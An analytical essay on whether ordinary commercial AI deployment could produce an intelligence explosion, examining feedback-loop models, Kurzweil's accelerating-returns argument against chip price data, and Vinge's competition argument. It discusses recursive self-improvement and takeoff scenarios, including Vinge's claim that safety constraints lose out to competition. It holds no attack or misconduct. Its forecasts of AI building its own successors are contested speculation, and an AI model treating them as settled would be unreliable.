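# Could ordinary commercial deployment of AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

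## What an intelligence explosion is and how products could feed one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI at an increasing rate, so that capability grows far faster than before. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

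A company that sells chatbots and coding tools builds AI systems, uses them in its own work, and spends the proceeds on building better ones. Economists have begun to model this as a set of feedback loops. It is an empirical question whether these loops are strong enough for successive product releases to lead to the intelligence explosion Good described. People who discuss the idea usually picture instead one laboratory, often a secret one, that crosses a threshold and pulls away from everybody else.

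### Recursive self-improvement and plain fast progress

Good's argument relies on what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build an even better one. Definitions of the term vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work. Ord's broader definition suits commercial products better, because a product can speed up its maker's research long before it can do that research alone.

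In the wide sense, though, recursive self-improvement is common and mostly undramatic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips run better chip-design software. That loop continued for decades without an explosion. They use "explosion" only for AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years.

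Steady progress can be very fast indeed. Developers have multiplied the computing power that goes into training notable models by four or five every year since 2010. Machines could overtake people at one skill after another on that basis, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, notes that this would still only be a gradual surpassing. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, likewise separates the intelligence explosion from a general speeding-up of technology or the economy. (The word "Singularity" blurs the two. In Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* it means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, while Ray Kurzweil uses it for the near-vertical phase of exponential growth.)

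*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for telling the cases apart. The test holds fixed everything that enters from outside, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of chips. If AI progress still speeds up, the AI systems themselves must be causing the acceleration, which the economists call self-sustaining. Acceleration that happens only because firms hire more people and buy more chips fails the test.

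This analysis undermines Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A machine may design a better one, but the next improvement may be so much harder that progress slows down. Experiments, data or human decisions may also hold up progress, however quickly the machine thinks. Cunningham and colleagues make both points, which imply that even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion.

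The test also needs care when a company spends its AI's earnings on chips. Those chips are not really an outside input, because better AI paid for them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore build a fuller version of their model in which the AI's earnings fund growth in compute (the computing power for training, running and experimenting with models). Progress that the simple model treats as the result of spending alone can count as part of the loop in the fuller one.

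### Three kinds of growth

Writers use "explosion" to describe more than one shape of growth curve. The table follows a hypothetical measure of AI capability that first doubles after two years. It gives the number of years from the start to the end of each later doubling, under three assumptions about how long the doublings take.

| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: each takes 2 years | Faster than exponential: 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … years | Infinite at a finite date: 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years |
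|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | 7.20 | 3.999996 |
| No limit | infinite | never | never | 4 |

Under exponential growth, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms, and the doubling time never changes. In the right-hand column, a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. Ord takes this series from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The middle column lies between the two. Its first doubling of capability makes improvement four times as fast, the second triples that speed,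 and much later doublings slightly more than double it. The doubling times keep shrinking, so this growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but they shrink slowly enough that their sum has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity.

After three doublings, the two accelerating columns are only two months apart. Someone living through the early part of either curve would find it very hard to tell which one it was.

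Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on which of these columns count. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict definition, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues prefer to define it as years of progress squeezed into months, which could happen on either accelerating curve. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and takes the infinite date as a sign that something the equations omit must take over before then. Such a curve can still describe a large stretch of real growth.

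Ord's own contribution is about generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the loop, from one improvement to the next that it makes possible. If that time has any minimum, however short, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how much each generation gains. Generations would have to shorten quickly towards zero for that to happen. The middle kind of growth doesn't require this, because generations that always last three months can bring one doubling, then two, then four. A company that must train, test and release each model before the next can benefit from it has a minimum generation time, so the middle column is the more realistic picture of a commercial explosion, though such growth would still feel explosive.

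### How an AI company works, and three feedback loops

An AI company first trains a model, using thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. It then runs the finished model for customers, who pay a subscription or a price per use, and each answer uses more compute. The company spends this revenue, together with money from investors, on staff, chips and work towards the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model. They also report that AI companies fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue. Sales therefore bring in cash and also help persuade investors to put in more.

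Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves.

In the software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. This loop needs no factory. Its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

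In the chip technology feedback loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Developers then use the better chips to train and run better AI. This loop doesn't require new factories, but existing ones often need refitting. Manufacturers can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an advance at ASML requires building new machines and installing them in the factories, which causes delays of many months.

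The chip production feedback loop does need new factories, which take years to build. AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

Forethought expects companies to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data on how they do it. Once AI does all the work in a loop, Forethought estimates the chance that the loop would accelerate on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and at about 90% for the three together. It calls these numbers very rough, and they don't account for regulation or war. The estimates depend on returns to research, which measure how much progress results from doubling research effort.

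So the slowest loop is also the one most likely to accelerate, according to the paper. An intelligence explosion could therefore build up across industry rather than inside a secret laboratory. In the paper's gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough by themselves to cause an explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, with long waits for factories, and speeds up until the doubling time falls to a few months or less. Such an explosion would need mines, power stations and a great deal of money over many years, and for most of those years it would look like an industrial boom.

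The loops also differ in how much they depend on customers. A company could in principle run the software loop on chips it already owns, but somebody has to pay a supplier for more or better chips.

### Four routes from selling products to an explosion

Commercial deployment, meaning the sale or free release of AI products in successive versions, could feed these loops in four ways.

1. Sales pay for compute. A better model brings in more revenue, the company buys more chips with it, and the chips go into a better model; Cunningham and colleagues regard this as self-evidently happening already inside individual firms.
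2. Products become tools for AI researchers. Improvements in the Claude chatbot turned into better coding agents and then into autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) relates, and by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase.
3. Customers' use supplies training experience. Every job that a customer gives a model can leave a record of what worked and what failed, which the developer may be able to use in training the next one.
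4. Automation of the wider economy raises output and investment. Higher output finances further research, in the economic feedback loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe, and the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if nobody automated research.

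A feedback loop can contribute to an intelligence explosion even if it is too weak to cause one alone. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop is a chain of links, such as the link from capability to revenue or from training compute to capability. The strength of a link is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. The strengths of separate loops add together, and growth accelerates by itself once the total exceeds 1. With invented numbers, a research loop of 0.7 and a revenue loop of 0.4 would each be too weak alone, but a company with both would have a total of 1.1.

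Davidson and colleagues get a result of this kind from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors produces growth that tends toward infinity within six years. The simulation is too simple to predict when this would happen, but it suggests that a little automation elsewhere can strengthen a software feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues, however, leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect the larger ones to run more slowly.

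A route to an intelligence explosion is commercial when companies take each step for ordinary business reasons. A company releases a better coding agent because customers will pay for it. Its own engineers adopt the agent because they get more done, and the company orders more chips when it expects demand to exceed what its current chips can supply. Nobody making these decisions has to want an intelligence explosion or even think one is possible. Competition adds to the incentive, since automating AI research would give a company what Chan and colleagues call "a major competitive edge".

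The leading companies have mixed motives. Chan and colleagues say these companies aim to automate AI research, and some of their staff surely care about more than next year's sales. The route still counts as ordinary commercial deployment if the same steps would have made business sense without the larger ambition. A company that keeps its best model off the market and uses it only to speed up its own research is harder to classify. It may still be seeking profit, but its customers contribute only money to the feedback loop.

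## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

The idea that ordinary business could carry AI past human intelligence predates today's AI companies. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded firms selling text-reading and speech-recognition software, built a general theory around it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology grows at least exponentially because each generation of tools helps make the next, and that the main force behind this growth is the profit from better products. His argument doesn't depend on a secret project or a single breakthrough.

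### Why returns would accelerate

Kurzweil's argument starts with the tools used to build computers. In a talk from around 2002, published by Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Each new computer therefore took less time to design and could run better design software than the one before.

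A technology also attracts more money as it gets cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil treats this as a second feedback loop, which makes the growth rate itself grow. His evidence is a plot of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about once a year by 2000.

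Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth from any particular method eventually ends. Progress with one method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes rapid and then levels off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, follows such a curve, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But integrated circuits were already the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and growth had continued through every change.

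Kurzweil argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that as a method matures, investors start paying for research into its successor, which by then usually works in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, so the computer industry could switch to them.

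This explains well why a market tends to have a replacement ready, since people who buy radios can keep a technology in production until computer makers need it. But as a law, it generalises from four transitions between methods, and it doesn't guarantee that the next method will arrive on time or improve as quickly as the last. Kurzweil thought it obvious that the sixth method would be three-dimensional circuitry, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. Most of the gains since then have come from silicon chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, so he was right to expect a successor but largely wrong about what it would be.

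### Millions of small advances

Kurzweil expected human-level machines to result from "millions of small advances, each with their own particular economic justification". He wrote that tens of thousands of projects were already making machines a little more intelligent in various ways, because intelligent machines are valuable, and that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop them.

Kurzweil's example is one of his companies, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which sold speech-recognition software. Whenever the company produced a slightly more intelligent version, customers valued it more and sales rose. The previous version would then sell for perhaps a quarter of the new one's price, and Kurzweil says of versions two generations old that "we couldn't even give those away". The software of the three main surviving competitors stayed very close in intelligence, and some companies that fell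 behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business.

Customers gained a great deal from this competition. Kurzweil gives typical figures for speech-recognition software in three years:

| | 1985 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Understands continuous speech | No | No | Yes |
| Training time for each user (minutes) | 180 | 60 | 5 |
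| Accuracy | Poor | Fair | Good |

Part of the reason is that software is cheap to copy. Kurzweil's researchers spent years training one computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, correcting its errors as they went. A customer could then download the trained patterns in seconds. The company paid for the training once and could sell the result any number of times, as companies that sell AI models do today.

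The example shows that competition can force a whole industry to keep making its products smarter, even if no firm has a long-term plan. It is less convincing as an example of accelerating returns. Revenue from one version could pay for work on the next, but speech recognition did little to help programmers write better speech recognition software. A coding agent can both sell in a market that rewards intelligence and speed up its maker's research.

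### The equations

Kurzweil also turned the argument into a small mathematical model. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed amount of money, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model makes two assumptions:

V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · (the sum of V over all the time so far)

According to the first, twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power per dollar. According to the second, computers help people learn how to build computers, so knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to their power. Together they give dW/dt = kW, where k = C₁C₂. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is

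W = W₀ · e^(kt)

where W₀ is the knowledge people started with. (Kurzweil leaves out this initial stock, and without it W would strictly stay at zero for ever, but that is easy to repair.) The result is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which means that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Economists now describe these returns to research as r = 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort doubles efficiency.

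To get growth that accelerates, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. The essay gives the result as

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

and describes it as a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. That is a mistake. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the exponent here is a constant times t², and the growth rate rises by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. With spending N = e^(gt), the equation to solve is dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, and the exact solution is

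W = W₀ · exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

This is a true double exponential, so Kurzweil's assumptions lead to his conclusion, although the algebra in his essay doesn't. For example, if the growth rate is 20% a year in year 10 and 40% in year 20, the printed formula gives 60% in year 30 and 80% in year 40, while the exact solution gives 80% and 160%. Even the exact solution stays finite at every date.

A more serious difficulty is that the acceleration comes from spending (N), which the equations assume grows regardless of how good computers are. If N stays constant, Kurzweil's model gives only steady exponential growth, so it fails Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration.

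Kurzweil makes a stronger claim in his prose than these equations do, because he writes that success attracts more money. Suppose that computing power initially doubles once a year and that spending rises by 1% for every 10% increase in power. With that one change, computing power in the model becomes infinite after about fourteen and a half years. Even if better products increase budgets only slightly, that is enough to turn steady growth into runaway growth, as long as returns to research don't diminish.

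Kurzweil's own data suggest that they do diminish. The essay fits the following formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. In the exact solution of the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so the model matches this figure only if spending on computation also rose 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. It must have risen far more. Kurzweil reports that American high-tech venture capital alone grew from just over $1 billion to about $15 billion in the four years to 1999. The extra spending evidently produced much less extra progress than the model assumes, which fits the later finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find.

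### The forecasts against real chips

The fitted formula can be a good forecast even if its derivation is wrong. For $1,000, it gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and ten times as many in 2026. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On that basis, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

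Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A chip can do more calculations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, so Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying calculations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 8 gives calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI. The table converts the measurements to the $1,000 that Kurzweil uses and compares them with the formula for 2026.

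| What $1,000 buys | Calculations per second | Times below the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula for 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | about 1,260 |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 630 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 245 |

The figure for Google's chip looks better than it would at a market price, because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Correcting for inflation would help Kurzweil's case, nearly halving each gap if the formula's constant dollars are those of about 2000. The figures also use peak speeds and purchase prices. Real workloads run slower, and purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out about its own series.

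The comparison also depends on what Kurzweil counted as a calculation. According to the essay, the figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation that a neural network does in its connections, which Kurzweil expected to cost at least 100 times less than calculations on an ordinary Pentium processor. If we generously multiply the measured numbers by 100 to allow for this, the average AI chip is at about a sixth of the formula's value, or only about two and a half years late.

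The case for applying the discount is weak. AI chips already specialise in neural-network calculations, and the table's 8-bit operations are of that kind, so the discount would count the same saving twice. The formula also has no jump at 2000 where the discount could come in, and it reproduces Kurzweil's published dates without the discount. Unadjusted, the average 8-bit figure for late 2025 matches the formula's value for 2017.

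For an argument about acceleration, the growth rate matters more than the level. The formula implies that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, should now double every ten and a half months. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, while the formula implies a nearly 800-fold increase between those years.

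An online defence of the curve, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, replies that measurements over a few years capture only one method's S-curve, and that a trend which has held since 1900 is the better guide. It extrapolates to roughly a thousandfold improvement between 2023 and 2030. At a steady rate, that would have meant about a fifteenfold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, but Epoch AI's figures show a gain of two and a half times. In the comments, a former chip designer made the more basic objection that successive hundredfold improvements in performance per dollar have taken longer: six years up to 2003, then nine, then eleven.

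The slowdown was especially clear in the 2010s. AI Impacts, another research group, found that the cheapest hardware for standard 32-bit arithmetic improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. That measure misses the gains from low-precision AI chips, so it understates progress in AI hardware over the period. Still, growth since 2000 looks exponential but uneven, and I see no sign of the steadily shortening doubling times that the double exponential requires.

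Kurzweil's description of the trend has changed. In an interview with Science Friday about the book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil called the price-performance of computing "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is a plain exponential. The point of the graph in 2001 had been that the line was not straight. In a 2024 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil put a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, and the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion times. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. By this count too, the chip's price-performance is lower than the 2001 formula predicts, by a factor of nearly fifty.

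The predicted dates have nonetheless stayed the same. An interview in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* still gives 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity. These dates are easier to maintain partly because Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the computation required. He told Science Friday that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, 20,000 times less than his 2001 estimate for the brain.

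### The complexity brake

Kurzweil acknowledges that cheap hardware doesn't produce intelligence by itself. In a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves focused their objection on the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument. Human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They call this effect the complexity brake in a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*.

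In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. One of those arguments is that the brain's design should be manageable because the genome, without its repetitions, holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes of design information, according to the list of replies in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a small amount of design information can produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil estimated in the 2001 essay that experience makes a brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

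AI developers have since made a lot of progress by training large neural networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to make progress in AI depend so heavily on neuroscience, and so was Kurzweil, who called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" route to intelligent software. The dispute remains unsettled because Allen and Greaves's objection still applies in a more general form. If each advance in AI requires more knowledge than the last, better tools may only be enough to keep progress from slowing down.

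### Economic growth and the choice of milestones

The economist Arnold Kling worked out what Kurzweil's theory would mean for incomes if it were true. Kurzweil held that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. Because technological progress drives productivity, Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, took annual productivity growth of 3.5% in the decade to 2005 and doubled it to 7% for the decade to 2015 and 14% for the decade to 2025. Output per worker would then be more than seven times as high in 2025 as in 2005, and an average income of $35,000 would have grown to more than $250,000 in constant dollars. Kling hoped this would happen, and noted that productivity growth had been speeding up since the early 1990s.

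American productivity growth came nowhere near Kling's figures. It fell back after 2005 and stayed in the low single digits. Kurzweil's 2001 essay had already argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality, so a $1,000 computer counts as $1,000 of output however much better it is than one from ten years before. But the essay puts the resulting error at about a percentage point a year, with something more for entirely new products, and the gap between Kling's figures and the actual ones is many times that. Computing became enormously cheaper over those twenty years without making the rest of the economy grow at anything like the same rate. This matters for any route to an intelligence explosion that depends on general economic growth.

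The broader claim about the pace of history is harder to test, because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil supports it with a series of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. A critic can object that the intervals depend on which events the compiler chooses to include. The blog Reconcilosophy (2018) makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil and his followers neglect precise definitions and careful checking of data. Kurzweil addressed the objection about selection in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting milestones from fifteen lists by other people, which show the same pattern. Kurzweil didn't choose those events personally, but the bias remains if all the compilers remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, as people generally do.

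The numbers for the milestones are also unstable. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the twenty-first century adds up to nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil reaches 20,000 by assuming that the doubling time also shrinks. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess follows a version in which one doubling takes fourteen years, the next seven, and so on, and finds that it soon becomes absurd. These intervals add up to only twenty-eight years, so progress would become infinite before 2030, whereas in Kurzweil's equations it doesn't become infinite at any date.

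### Fast growth without a break

One passage in the 2001 essay resembles Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who make themselves more intelligent still. Once they think a million times faster, they make a century of progress in an hour. But this loop is not part of the model, in which knowledge grows with the quantity of computing and intelligence stays constant.

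If its assumptions held, the model would establish very fast growth with no sudden break. Kurzweil states that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates remain finite. Companies would go on releasing slightly better products for ordinary commercial reasons, and each step would resemble the one before but be larger and come sooner. A runaway would require self-sustaining acceleration, which the equations don't contain. Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in the notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), and listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may still be arguing about afterwards.

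## Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge expected a more abrupt change than Kurzweil did. A mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, he presented his argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, eight years before Kurzweil's essay. Both men assumed that people would buy smarter machines. Vinge concluded that if greater-than-human intelligence is possible, nobody will be able to prevent it, because every step towards it gives somebody an advantage over a rival.

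### Four paths and a deadline

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge took the number of paths as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work.

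The first three paths depend on better hardware, so Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computers. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and gave specific dates because AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years making vaguer predictions. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he describes thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same range.

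Vinge's forecast could still prove right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If that happened before 2031, there would be a good case that Vinge was right.

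Vinge argues that progress toward the Singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a law forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argues that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

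Vinge's claim is about incentives, but a ban or a voluntary delay fails only if some rival is also able to build the same thing soon afterwards. He doesn't discuss how many rivals there would be or how far behind they would be, and both matter a great deal to whether anyone can slow down.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that work on networks and interfaces, though more mundane than the AI projects people usually imagine, could also lead to superhuman intelligence. He called this route intelligence amplification. Every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on makes them, in some sense, more intelligent than they naturally are. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get a top score on any existing written intelligence test.

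Vinge also thought that adding to human intelligence would probably be much easier than building pure AI. Human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so developers can add to them without first understanding how they work. Most of the developers doing this didn't recognise it as a path to anything superhuman, because they were making office software or communication tools.

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original symposium text, includes a list of projects, several of which were already commercial:

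- **Portable interfaces** would let people use computers and networks without sitting at a desk. Vinge noted that companies were already putting a lot of effort into these because the economic advantages were so clear.
- **Groupware**, software for teams on a shared network, was already "a very popular commercial pursuit". Vinge wanted its designers to treat the team as one combined organism, with software that keeps the group's attention on its task and separates each member's expertise from their ego.
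- **Decision support systems** gave managers answers, rather like an oracle. Vinge wanted guidance to flow in both directions, with the user steering the program as much as the program informed the user.
- **The Internet** was progressing fastest of all and might cause the Singularity before anything else did. Vinge thought that computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that administrators exchanged on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

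Vinge then turned to more exotic proposals, such as direct links into the brain. He estimated that even a link of 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. He had hoped to show that intelligence amplification was safer than AI but ended up unsure, partly because amplified people would form "a rather sinister elite" with humanity's evolved taste for deadly competition.

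Companies have since built much of the commercial part of this list. Billions of people carry a networked computer, and shared documents and online meetings are routine. None of this produced a superhuman entity in Vinge's sense. The Internet did help produce modern AI, because its users wrote an enormous amount of text that developers later used to train language models. Vinge expected each field to find uses for the other's advances, but this connection was an accident, since the people who ran discussion forums in 2005 weren't trying to supply training data.

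### Chess teams and other partnerships

Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out whether a person could use a strong program to get "something even better". Garry Kasparov, the world champion, tried this in 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer and drew their match 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, two American amateurs running three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for working with the machines.

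So Vinge was right about chess for a while. But programs kept improving and people didn't, so the human partner had less and less to add. A person who overrules a modern chess program is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, top players now draw almost every game.

Research on other tasks shows a similar dependence on who is better to begin with. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, so amplification is real. On average, however, it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the experiments illustrate the difference:

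| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were better than the AI at recognising birds also seem to have known when to trust it, while those who were worse at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right. People and AI together did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, than on choosing between options, but only a minority of the experiments covered creative work.

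Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a 2025 field experiment at Procter & Gamble that comes closer to Vinge's idea of groupware. They gave 776 professionals real product-development problems, and individuals with an AI assistant produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without one. The experiment shows that software can replace a colleague's contribution, but because it did not test AI alone, it does not show that the remaining person is still needed.

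These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. If the pattern holds, more tasks will move from the first row of the table towards the second as models improve. Intelligence amplification would then be a stage on the way to AI that works alone, as it was in chess, and companies would pass through it by selling better assistants. The stage could still matter a lot, because an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve the next model is an amplified human in Vinge's sense, and that next model may require less help from engineers.

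### A sudden start, or a glut

Kurzweil's curve has no break in it, whereas Vinge expected the Singularity to arrive faster than any previous technical revolution. He thought it might surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He was willing to consider what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

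Vinge expected rapid progress because he considered the quality of minds as well as the quantity of computing. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can imagine the consequences of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a greater intelligence running such simulations faster still would be as big a change as the one from animals to humans, and it could work on designing a successor. He warned against imagining only a human mind at high speed, which he called weak superhumanity, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might still not arrive at any human insight.

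The analogy makes a large jump plausible but doesn't establish how long it would take. Human intelligence took a very long time to change the world. So far, AI has also arrived in many publicly sold versions, each a bit better than the last, which looks more like Kurzweil's description. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates the latest acceleration to "roughly this summer" and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A change that insiders can date only to a season is slower than the blink of an eye but sharper than anything in Kurzweil's equations.

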